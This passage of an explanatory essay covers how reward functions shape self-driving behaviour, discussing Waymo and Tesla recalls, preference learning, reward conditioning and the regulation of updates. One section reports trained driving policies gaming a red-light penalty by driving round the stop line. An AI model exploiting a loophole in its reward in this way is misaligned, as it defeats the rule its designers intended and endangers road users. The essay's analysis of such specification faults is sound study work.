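Sisask and colleagues deliberately included such reckless drivers so that the policy would meet varied traffic. A training reward like this one helps produce a policy, but deciding whether that policy is fit for the road requires a separate standard, and they consider their collision rates too high for real use. Wei and colleagues found that using a separate standard can also improve training. Their method retries failed drives in several styles and learns from the best attempt. Choosing that attempt by whether the car arrived safely, then by harm to other vehicles and by arrival time, led to a score of 66.6, compared with 63.4 when the choice was based on the reward for the style in use.

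### Wrong weight, missing attribute or exploitable measure

The Tartu study shows why developers need to identify the kind of fault. A higher weight can correct a collision penalty that is too low, but it cannot make a car follow a rule that has no term in the reward, and it may not close a loophole.

The Tartu collision penalty is too small for real traffic. For the reward to require 100,000 km between collisions on the same 400-metre runs, a crash halfway would have to score about −500,000 instead of −1. Knox and colleagues suggest finding such numbers by expressing every attribute in money. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip were worth $20 more than staying at home, a function using that value would score driving and staying at home equally at one death per 580,000 trips.

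Even that would be a weak standard. If each trip took half an hour, it would allow more than three times the fatal accident rate of human drivers, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put at one per million hours. Most passengers who don't take a self-driving car will travel some other way, so doing better than staying parked is only a minimum requirement. Comparing the car with a careful human driver on the same trip is a stricter test.

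The stop lines are an example of a missing attribute. The reward had no term for giving way, so there was no weight to raise. Adding a term is difficult because Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to determine whether a car yielded. They suggest learning this from human driving instead. The effect of a missing term can also depend on where developers test. In *Driving is a Game*, removing the collision terms did more harm on a highly interactive benchmark than on nuPlan. A team that tested only in quiet traffic could wrongly conclude that it didn't need the collision terms.

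The red-light penalty was meant to make cars wait at red lights, but it depended only on whether a car touched a line, so cars could avoid it by driving round the line. They did this even with the penalty at its maximum, and a higher penalty would make the detour even more favourable than crossing the line. The researchers propose an extra penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red, whichever lane the car uses.

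The same behaviour can involve more than one fault. The reward has a term for driving in the right direction, which subtracts at most 0.025 per step when the car faces the wrong way. If the simulator applies this penalty in the oncoming lane, four seconds there are penalised as much as running the light, but a quick detour is penalised less. A higher weight on direction might stop the detours, but it would also penalise a car that briefly uses the oncoming lane to pass a stopped van.

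## Why a fixed base behaviour can become hard to change

Once developers know what is wrong with a utility function, they may be able to rewrite the formula in an afternoon, but the way the car drives can stay the same for much longer, sometimes for good reasons.

### Utility function, policy and behaviour

A car's utility function, the policy developers trained with it, and the behaviour people see on the road can each stay fixed while the car is in service. Changing one doesn't always change the others.

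| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Utility function | Policy and behaviour | A developer raises the jerk penalty in a training reward but doesn't retrain the network |
| Policy | Utility function | A team retrains a network with the same reward and more data |
| Utility function and policy | Behaviour in a given situation | Raising the collision penalty from 10 to 50 million seconds doesn't stop a car from passing the cyclist at a risk of one in 10 million |
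| Behaviour | Utility function and policy | The self-play policy of Cornelisse and colleagues crashes more often among recorded human drivers than among copies of itself |

Waymo's trouble with school buses in 2025 is a real-world example. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Its software has features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software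 could calculate that a waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car would move off.

As an invented example, suppose holding up a bus has a penalty of 50, driving on has a penalty of 20, and the software estimates a 10 per cent chance that the car is in a bus's way. Waiting has an expected penalty of 5, which is less than 20, so the car waits. If a new prediction method raises the estimate to 60 per cent, the expected penalty for waiting rises to 30 and the car drives on, although nobody has changed the penalties. A developer could correct the prediction or raise the penalty for driving on above 50, which would keep the car still even if it were certain to be in the way.

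Waymo changed the priorities so that its cars no longer put getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights. The company doesn't disclose whether those priorities are weights in a formula, written rules or something a network learned, so the case can't show that an explicit utility function was at fault. It does show that the same priorities can be harmless with one prediction method and lead to illegal driving with another.

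### Reasons to keep behaviour fixed

Test results for one version of the software may not hold for the next. In the school bus fault, engineers changed how the cars predicted traffic, and the cars began to break a rule they had previously followed. Frequent releases also leave little time to collect evidence. Waymo began to replace the faulty release after 11 weeks, which is too short to measure the rate of an event as rare as a fatal crash. These problems are a reason to test every change rather than to stop making changes.

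Other road users also need to predict what a car will do. A cyclist who knows how much room a car will leave can hold a steady line. But a car can behave consistently and still surprise people. On California's freeways, police sometimes create a "traffic break", or rolling road block, by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on so that nobody can pass. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that this often gives crews time to clear debris or an accident ahead. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car anyway. A self-driving car that tried to pass every traffic break would be consistent, but it would alarm the people around it and would have to change its behaviour to become predictable to them.

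To assign blame for a fault, investigators need a record of which software version a car was running. This is easier when cars share a standard behaviour. Waymo could trace the school bus fault to one release, list the cars that had it and link 12 traffic citations to it. If every car had kept learning on its own, or every passenger had chosen different weights, investigators might have had to reconstruct thousands of versions. But a company can keep such a record while updating its software often.

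The remaining argument for fixed behaviour is that safety limits should not be loosened for convenience. Almost any cut in a safety margin benefits the passenger, who arrives sooner, and the company, which can fit in another ride. According to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, people in San Francisco and Los Angeles complained about slow trips across the city before Waymo could use freeways there. Cyclists have no comparable influence over the company, so a limit that it can easily change may gradually be loosened to suit passengers. Fixing the limit prevents this, but it also preserves a limit that was too lax to begin with. The argument therefore works only if the limit can still be tightened when there is evidence of danger.

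These are good reasons to keep behaviour the same between tests, tell outsiders what it is and stop passengers from loosening its limits, but they don't justify keeping a behaviour after a better one has passed the same tests.

### Reasons to let it change

The fixed behaviour may be wrong. Seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues evaluated gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a trip than to staying parked, and fixing any of those seven in place would have preserved that error.

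Behaviour that is right in one place can also be wrong in another. Many countries have no rule about stopping for school buses, and drivers outside California may never encounter a traffic break. Sisask and colleagues treated stop lines as yield lines to suit Tartu, but that would be a poor default in a city where a stop line means a full stop.

People's values also change, and people disagree about them at any given time. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue that developers can't settle what counts as safe through mathematics alone, because the idea is vague and the people affected dispute it. They want those people to be able to raise objections as a system develops. On this view, a larger survey would not necessarily reveal the right distance to leave beside a cyclist, and a developer who permanently fixes it at one metre takes a side in an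 open dispute. A car still has to leave some distance in the meantime, and changing it with every shift in opinion would make the car hard to predict. The argument therefore supports reviewing the distance regularly more than changing it often.

Finally, cars in the same fleet repeat the same errors. On 19 April 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo also reported, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that its cars shared a fault on faster roads, where they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they might be unable to cross.

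Identical software can make such errors worse without making them more frequent. Suppose ten cars reach a badly marked closure. If each has a human driver with an independent 10 per cent chance of misreading it, one car enters the works on average, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If all ten instead run software that misreads 10 per cent of such closures, the average is still one car, but all ten drive in at one closure in ten. CVaR, the average over the worst cases, captures this difference. Over the worst 10 per cent of closures, it is 2.8 cars with human drivers and ten with identical software. Real fleets fall between these two cases, since cars with the same software still arrive at different times and in different traffic.

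The same uniformity makes faults easier to fix. Waymo installed its school bus fix on all 3,067 affected cars in 12 days, faster than any driving school could retrain as many people.

### Routes to lock-in

*Lock-in* means that a behaviour stays because changing it has come to require a lot of effort or money, even when a better one is known. A safety limit that a company could easily change but chooses to keep is fixed but not locked in. A fault that nobody knows how to repair isn't locked in either.

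Whether a change is worth releasing depends partly on how much it improves the ride. Suppose testing and releasing it costs $5 million. If passengers value the change at $1 a ride, it pays for itself after 5 million rides, but at 1 cent a ride it takes 500 million. Small everyday faults, such as braking slightly late, are therefore more likely to go uncorrected than dangerous ones, which a regulator may force a company to fix. Companies can reduce the problem by testing many small improvements together, although this makes it harder to tell which of them caused a new fault.

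There are four main routes to lock-in, and the evidence for each covers only part of the argument:

| Route | What has evidence | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and retesting | Safety fixes take weeks to develop, check and install | Companies leave known minor faults in place because of the cost |
| Approval | California requires approval before some changes | Waiting for approval keeps worse driving on the road |
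| Adaptation by people and streets | California has written rules that rely on control of whole fleets | People or streets come to depend on one style of driving |
| Commercial reliance | Some passengers complain about slow rides | Lost revenue stops companies from making changes |

The school bus recall gives a rough timetable for retraining and retesting. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October 2025. On 30 October, the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it finished installing the fix on 17 November, after validation. Waymo was responding to a safety fault that was already producing traffic citations, so the timetable may not apply to a complaint about late braking. The fault also gives engineers a reason to leave tolerable driving alone, because it arose when a change to one part of the software disturbed behaviour that had worked before.

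Waiting for regulatory approval can add to the delay. According to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026), a company must submit an amended application to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and wait for approval before making certain changes, such as expanding the area where its cars operate. That example concerns where cars drive, not how they drive. The only decisions listed in the chronologies of Waymo's school bus and freeway recalls are those of the company's own committees, so neither provides evidence that a regulator delayed a software fix.

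California has also begun to build emergency procedures around self-driving fleets. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules that let emergency officials electronically order a company to make its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes. If fire crews come to rely on this, no company could safely drop the ability, though this lock-in would probably be good.

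Pedestrians may adapt too. Adam Millard-Ball's game-theory model in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) predicts that people will step into the road more freely once they know that self-driving cars will stop for them. If so, a later version that yielded less would endanger people who had learned to trust the old one, even if the new driving style would have been better had cars used it from the start. If a city removed traffic lights because the cars always yielded, the change would be even harder. Developers might then train new policies on recordings of streets where these changes had already happened, which would make the existing style look natural. Each of these steps is plausible, but the model only predicts how people will behave.

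Commercial reliance probably depends on who owns the cars. Waymo owns all the cars it has recalled, so it can install new software without asking anyone. A manufacturer that has sold cars to private buyers might find it harder to make those cars slower or more cautious, because the buyers paid for the earlier behaviour.

### Waymo on closed freeways

In 2026, closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic by hand tested how quickly Waymo could change its cars' behaviour. The freeway problem began with the incidents in April and May. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, the day after the seven cars entered closed lanes. It began installing new software on 16 June, started to resume freeway service on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards and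 made cars slow down when they might be in one.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. The table combines dates from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
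|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents occur in closed freeway lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| 6 November | Waymo completes an update for junctions under manual control |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents occur |
| 11 November | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
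| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo confirms that it has halted freeway rides elsewhere |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls with NHTSA |

On Interstate 280, the car briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". As Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), the department cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. The ban applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*.

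The two recalls appear to cover the same 4,488 cars. A company can remedy this kind of recall with a software update, without bringing the cars to a workshop. Waymo finished the update for junctions under manual control 13 days before filing. That recall followed a collision in which a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes at the end of November and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

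### What went wrong in the software

In its report on the earlier freeway recall, Waymo attributed the incidents to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. If the software recognises the cones but still steers between them to avoid a slow lorry, it has made a bad trade-off, and a higher penalty for entering the construction zone could help. A higher penalty would not help if the software doesn't recognise the zone.

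Waymo's public account of the November closed-lane recall describes how a car enters a closed lane under unusual circumstances and keeps going, but doesn't give a cause. The collision at the junction looks like a problem with hidden information, because the car had to act on an instruction after losing sight of the person who gave it. A planner that tracks what it can no longer see might have kept following the instruction. But Waymo hasn't explained what its software did at that moment, and its statements don't establish that a utility function, explicit or learned, was at fault in either recall.

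### Fast updates and slow repairs

Waymo can change its code quickly. It updated 3,067 cars in 12 days in 2025 and 3,871 cars in 13 days in June 2026. Similar incidents continued or returned after both updates.

It is harder to tell how much the updates helped. Waymo's report on the earlier freeway recall lists 13 cars entering construction zones in April and May, and the company counted 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. The rates can't be compared without the number of freeway miles driven in each period.

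The school bus figures show that the behaviour persisted after Waymo's software fix, but they don't show that the fix was useless. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo had finished installing it. But the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before then, and almost a year passed between the fix and the inquiry. If the count covers that whole time, most incidents would fall after the fix even if it had cut their rate by three quarters. Waymo reports no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

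A behaviour that persists like this isn't necessarily locked in. Waymo changed its software to handle closed lanes, then found that the change didn't cover every closure its cars met. The slow part was discovering which situations the new version still got wrong. There is no sign that the company had a working fix and held it back because of the cost.

Waymo did know of one safer behaviour, staying off freeways, and in May it had restricted freeway driving within a day. In November, three more closed-lane incidents occurred four days after the one near Burlingame, and the DMV imposed its ban two days later. Waymo may have continued some freeway driving because it was reluctant to lose the rides, because it viewed the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", or because it believed the restrictions already in place would be enough. Its later decision to stop freeway rides in three areas outside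 California, where the DMV had no authority, is evidence against a strong commercial lock-in.

The ban could still lead to lock-in of a different kind. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, it will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no timeline. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, but collecting evidence with a test fleet is slow. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about one every 3.6 days. At that rate, if incidents were independent, the whole fleet would have only a 5 per cent chance of driving for 11 days without one, so such a gap would be fairly good evidence of improvement. A test fleet covering a fiftieth of the distance would need about 18 months without an incident to provide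 the same evidence. Simulation and staged closures could shorten this if they resemble the closures that caused the problems.

If Waymo finds a good remedy early in that period, its cars could keep avoiding freeways mainly because it takes so long to collect proof that the remedy works. This locked-in caution would protect road workers, but it would also make rides longer, and some passengers would choose human drivers instead. Waymo claims that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If anything close to that held on freeways, some of those passengers would be taking a greater risk.

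## Ways to adjust driving behaviour after deployment

In its recalls, Waymo corrected every car in the fleet at once. Passengers can change how a car drives by choosing a setting or giving feedback that the software learns from. Lawmakers can change what every developer must do. These methods differ in how fast they work and who bears the risk if a change turns out badly.

### Profiles that the driver selects

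The simplest way to adjust a car is to pick from a menu. Tesla's Full Self-Driving has five speed profiles. The Model Y owner's manual, in Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes them roughly as follows:

| Profile | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Sloth (default) | Stays at or below the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and rarely changes lane |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and follows the flow of traffic |
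| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lane more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with frequent lane changes |

Only the description of the Sloth profile mentions the speed limit. According to release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.15.6*, the software sets its speed based on the profile, the limit and the surrounding traffic. That speed may differ from the limit, and the driver remains responsible for it.

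Earlier versions of Tesla's software let drivers set a maximum speed. The news site News18a reports that Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy called such a setting an "anti-pattern" and prefers to train the software to suit individual drivers. Some owners say that the Standard profile drives too fast, that Mad Max sometimes stays below the limit, and that the profiles change from one update to the next. These are anecdotes, but they point to a weakness of named profiles. An update can change how the car drives in Standard without the driver changing any setting, and such a change is harder to check than whether the car exceeds a set maximum of 50 km/h.

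The car also uses the last selected profile on the next drive, so somebody who chose Mad Max to catch a flight will still have it on the school run a week later unless they change it.

### The rolling-stop recall

In October 2020, Tesla released a "rolling stop" function that let cars pass through all-way-stop junctions at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. Drivers had to opt in through a mode called "Assertive", and the function appeared to violate state laws, according to Claims Journal (2022).

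In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. Three cover the setting, the type of junction and the car's speed. The others required good visibility, speed limits of 30 mph or less on every road into the junction, and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Tesla said it knew of no collisions or injuries linked to the function. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update.

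The conditions made a rolling stop much safer than it sounds, but those conditions depended on the car detecting everybody. A full stop gives the software more time to detect a pedestrian it has missed, and a car that stops only after detecting someone loses that protection. The driver's consent wasn't enough to justify it either, because the people crossing had not opted in.

Later federal actions have concerned Tesla's driving software more broadly. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test version of Full Self-Driving. The cars could make errors at junctions, such as going straight on from a turn-only lane, and didn't always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations that covers about 2.88 million cars (*ODI Resume*, 2025). A year later, the agency was reviewing a petition over claims that Tesla's robotaxis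 speed in active school zones (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026). The robotaxi fleet has about 1,000 vehicles.

In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Tesla for 33 details about each incident, including the software and map versions but not the selected speed profile. The agency also asked for vehicle logs, which may record the profile. Without that detail, investigators could mistake a fault in one profile for a fault in the whole system, or miss it by averaging results across profiles.

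### Weights learned from a passenger

A menu offers everyone the same few choices. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, from October 2026, instead learns three weights for each passenger: speed, smooth acceleration and motion sickness. Every quarter of a second, the controller plans ten seconds ahead and looks for the lowest total of

0.5 × (w_v J_v + w_M J_M + w_a J_a) + 0.5 × J_TTC

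The *J* terms penalise lost speed (*v*), motion sickness (*M*), acceleration (*a*) and a short time to collision (*TTC*). The three passenger weights start at one third each and always add up to 1.

The controller learns between drives. It compares pairs of one-minute drives and treats the one with the higher average emotion score as the passenger's preference. A real car would have to estimate this score by monitoring its occupants. The controller then updates its estimates of the weights with the same logit formula that Bıyık uses for comparisons. The planner receives the new weights after every eight drives. Each passenger takes 256 drives in total.

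The three passengers were simulated. Alice cared only about speed, Bob traded speed against acceleration and motion sickness, and Zoey liked speed until her symptoms reached a threshold, at which point her score dropped sharply. Each was tested with low, medium and high susceptibility to sickness, which gave nine scenarios with four test drives each.

Mean emotion scores improved in seven of the nine cases. With low susceptibility, Alice's average speed rose from 17.34 to 18.81 m/s, and her average sickness rose from 0.244 to 0.388 on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting). The higher speed would save her 45 seconds on a 10 km trip. Her average emotion score improved only because of a large gain in one of her four test drives. The other three did not improve.

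A weighted sum can keep sickness low on average without keeping it below a particular level. When Zoey was highly susceptible, for example, one of her four drives exceeded the threshold for 7.75 seconds, and her mean score fell from 0.746 to −33.25. A passenger who wants never to feel sick therefore needs a limit on sickness rather than a larger weight.

It is also unclear how well the method separates preferences. Hard acceleration leads to sickness, so different combinations of weights can explain the same choices. Two versions of the controller learned only two weights, one omitting the weight for sickness and the other the weight for acceleration. Each achieved the best mean score in four scenarios, while the full version did so in one.

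### When a passenger's choice endangers others

The controller's designers fixed the collision weight at 0.5 so that learning would change only the passenger's own trade-offs, but the balance between speed and safety can still shift. Speed starts with a third of the passenger's half of the total weight, or 0.17. After the controller learns from Alice with high susceptibility, the speed weight is 0.49, almost equal to the collision weight. One metre per second of lost speed then counts almost three times as much relative to a dangerous gap as it did before.

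The test drives are consistent with this. The shortest time to collision averaged 1.55 seconds in that version of Alice's drives, the lowest of the nine scenarios, and 4.50 seconds for Bob with low susceptibility. The comparison is rough, since each had only four drives and the traffic differed, but it suggests that a passenger's preference for speed can affect people in other cars by changing a safety weight that is supposed to be fixed.

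A separate supervisor checks the next 1.5 seconds of each plan and can replace the command. It intervened at 4.3 per cent of the steps in Alice's high-susceptibility drives and at no more than 1.25 per cent in any of Bob's scenarios. The full system had no collisions in 3,492 simulated drives, but these add up to only about 58 hours. The supervisor and the planner's emergency fallback also broke the car's motion limits at 106 steps. The highest sideways acceleration was 11.7 m/s², against a limit of 2.2, so the safety layer needs limits of its own.

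### Preferences that go stale

The method assumes that a passenger's preferences stay the same throughout learning. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, points out that habits change and that software updates can change what the car can do. Suppose a passenger chose gentle driving because an old version braked clumsily. If an update fixes the braking, the stored preference may keep the car slow for a reason that no longer exists. The opposite error is more dangerous, when a passenger learned to trust brisk driving in a version that handled it better than the current one does.

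Feng recommends comparing a long memory with a short one and with none, to see whether old information still improves decisions. Developers should also keep traceable records of software versions and changes to the memory. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a ride became worse because the car's driving changed or because its memory of the passenger's preferences was wrong. A simple precaution is to let preferences expire after a major update and ask the passenger again.

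### Personal or mandatory settings?

Philosophers and lawyers have argued over who should choose a car's settings, mostly with unavoidable crashes in mind. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) explore a control that a passenger could turn from altruistic through impartial to selfish. Such a control is attractive because people disagree about values, and a passenger who makes the choice can also take responsibility for it. In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, Gogoll and Müller (2017) reply that individual choice would lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody acts in their own interest and ends up worse off.

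The same argument applies to everyday driving. Suppose an assertive setting saves its passenger 10 seconds per trip but imposes delay and risk worth 15 seconds on people in other cars. Each passenger gains 10 seconds by choosing it, whatever the others choose. But if everyone chooses it, each gains 10 seconds and loses 15, so a mandatory considerate setting would leave them all 5 seconds better off.

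The conclusion depends on those numbers. If the setting delayed others by only 4 seconds, each passenger would still be 6 seconds ahead when everyone chose it, so passengers would face no dilemma. Cyclists and pedestrians bear part of the burden but have no setting to choose. This strengthens the case for a public standard on risks to people outside the car, but not for one on how the ride feels.

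Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, make a similar distinction for AI systems in general. They would let each user adjust the values a system acts on in small settings, but want the law to constrain those values in public settings with legal consequences.

### One policy trained on many rewards

A developer who wants to offer different driving styles could train a separate policy for each. *Reward conditioning* produces many styles from a single policy. Gigaflow, the simulator whose training method the Tartu study largely followed, is the clearest example. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe how it works:

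1. At the start of each simulated drive, the simulator gives every vehicle random reward coefficients from set ranges.
2. It calculates each vehicle's reward using that vehicle's own coefficients.
3. The network that controls all the vehicles receives those coefficients as inputs, along with the road, the traffic and the destination. It doesn't receive the coefficients of other vehicles.
4. Training strengthens the actions that earned more under the coefficients in force. The network learns, for example, to turn gently when the comfort input is high and to care less when it is low.
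5. After training, a developer sets the inputs to the desired values. The driving changes, but the network's parameters stay the same.

The table shows some of the ranges, along with the settings that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chose for a long test of cautious driving:

| Coefficient | Range in training | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
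| Crossing a stop line at a red light | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Uncomfortable acceleration or jerk | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Preferred position in the lane | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 |

With the cautious settings, the policy drove an average of 3 million km in simulation between incidents. The settings alone don't explain this figure, because every other vehicle was cautious too. The researchers also removed the random noise from the cars' motion and had the policy make decisions more than four times as often as in training. They say nobody can make claims about physical roads until the policy has been transferred there.

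As in the Tartu study, the reckless drivers give the policy varied traffic to learn from, and the developer can then select a careful style for the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest choosing the inputs that make the policy's driving most similar to recordings of an ideal driver.

Retraining would not have been expensive. The whole run covered 1.6 billion km at less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 in total. For a system like this, conditioning mainly saves time, because a new style is available at once, though it still has to be tested.

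### Settings outside the tested range

A conditioned policy learns only from the coefficients used in training. If a regulator asked for a collision penalty of 30, a developer could enter it, but the network has never received a value above 3. It might drive more carefully, exactly as before, or erratically, because nothing in the training ensures that its response extends linearly beyond that range. Even within the range, raising a coefficient may stop having any effect, as happened in the Tartu tests of the road-edge penalty.

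A combination of values can also be rare or untested even when every value is within its range. Ten of Gigaflow's reward values vary between vehicles. Testing five levels of each would mean almost 10 million combinations, all with enough driving to reveal rare failures. A developer who gives passengers only three controls with five levels each has 125 combinations to test, which is manageable in simulation.

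Ordinary drives are a poor test of the settings that matter most. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran 200 random sets of coefficients in recorded traffic scenes and looked for the ones that best explained the differences between the resulting paths. Lane position explained the most, followed by how closely the car had to approach each waypoint, and comfort came fourth. The collision and red-light coefficients weren't among the top six. A car with a dangerously low collision penalty may look normal until it is in a situation where the penalty matters.

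The effect of a coefficient also depends on the training environment. The simulator's red lights lasted at most 10 seconds, so that a car with a high red-light penalty would never gain by crossing early. The policy handled longer lights in other benchmarks, but if the waiting times in training were changed, the same penalty might lead to different driving behaviour.

### Choosing between finished policies

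*Multi-objective learning* leaves the weights open in another way. Ordinary training adds the attributes into one number before it begins. A multi-objective method keeps separate scores for journey time, comfort and so on, and produces a set of policies that strike different balances. Somebody chooses between them at the time of use. Suppose training yields four policies with these averages on the same trips:

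| Policy | Journey time | Hard brakes per trip |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | 6 |
| B | 22 minutes | 3 |
| C | 24.5 minutes | 2 |
| D | 26 minutes | 1 |

None of these policies beats another on both travel time and hard brakes. A is best for a passenger who would accept less than 40 seconds of delay to avoid a hard brake, B for one who would accept between 40 seconds and 2 minutes, and D for one who would accept more. C is best for a passenger who wants to arrive as fast as possible with no more than two hard brakes, but no weight selects it, so a method that searches only over weighted sums would never offer it.

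A short list of finished policies is easier to test than a continuous range of inputs, because the developer can run the full set of safety tests on each policy before release. But the passenger gets fewer choices, and the developer has to repeat the tests for every policy after each update.

### A feedback loop with society

A public standard for the risk that cars impose on cyclists needs a process for setting and revising it. Gros, Kester and colleagues make their Ethical Goal Function part of a *socio-technological feedback loop*, in which society states its values, a car acts on them, and people use the results to revise the values they stated.

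Aliman and Kester describe a process in which legislators set the bounds and the organisation that operates the system writes a goal function within them. The manufacturer tests the system before release and throughout its life. As it acts, the system reports counterfactuals, meaning what other courses of action would have led to. Auditors and courts can use these records, and legislators can use them to change the bounds. Aliman and Kester want every such function to be "updatable-by-design", because any moral view might turn out to be wrong.

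Developers can adjust driving behaviour after deployment only if they can change what the car aims for without rebuilding its ability to drive. A planner with an explicit scoring function allows this, as does a reward-conditioned policy within its trained range. A network trained purely by imitation does not, because it learned its priorities and driving skills from the same recordings.

The proposal is theoretical, and the loop could be slow. Aliman and Kester themselves warn that central regulation may lag behind the technology. The loop could also pass on errors, such as the implausible weights from the Dutch survey. Legislators who adopted a function based on a survey would first need to check it with methods like those of Knox and colleagues, instead of finding mistakes only once the cars are on the road.

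### Recording each change

To revise a goal sensibly, developers need a record of what it was and why it changed. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a document that developers update for as long as a system is in use. The document records what the system optimises, the assumptions behind that choice, what the designers expect to happen, and what evidence would show that they were wrong. Their examples include a chatbot and a traffic-control project. They argue that existing documentation describes a model at one moment and misses the effects of repeated updates.

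For a car, an entry might record that the developer has reduced the penalty for close following by a tenth, expects fewer cars to cut in, and will reverse the change if hard braking rises by more than 2 per cent. An outsider could then check the results against the entry. A record of the reward alone would not be enough. In Waymo's school bus fault, the new release changed the predictions, not the priorities, so a list of weights would have shown no change.

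Such records can also reveal drift. Suppose testing is too noisy to detect increases of up to 1 per cent in the collision rate. If 50 successive updates each raise the rate by 1 per cent, the total increase is 64 per cent, even though every version passed a comparison with the one before. Also comparing each new version with a fixed reference version would reveal the increase much earlier.

### Who approves an update?

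UN Regulation 156 sets rules for vehicle software updates, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must have an audited system for managing updates and keep a record of each one. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects an approved system or adds a function that wasn't there at approval. If the approval no longer covers the car, the manufacturer must have the approval extended or apply for a new one. Approved software carries an identification number, so an inspector can check which version a car is running.

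The regulation applies to software changes. A passenger who moves a slider doesn't change the software, so the original approval has to cover every slider position. This is another reason to keep the slider's range small.

The EU also has a separate regulation for fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, which requires manufacturers to show that they manage safety throughout a vehicle's life and to report on its performance in service. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to travel legally and at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in 2027. After a car is authorised, a company remains responsible for meeting these requirements, and the authorities can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

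The United States does not generally require federal approval of driving software before release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts when it suspects a defect. After a preliminary stage, it can move to an engineering analysis, as it did with Tesla's system for detecting bad visibility. If the agency finds a safety defect and the company does not issue a recall, a panel considers whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

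American companies can release an improvement without waiting for approval, but Tesla's rolling stop was in use for 15 months before the recall. Prior approval could have caught that function because it was explicitly programmed to break a stop rule. Approval would have been less likely to catch an unexpected interaction like the one behind Waymo's school bus fault, and it could have delayed the fix.

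### A layered design

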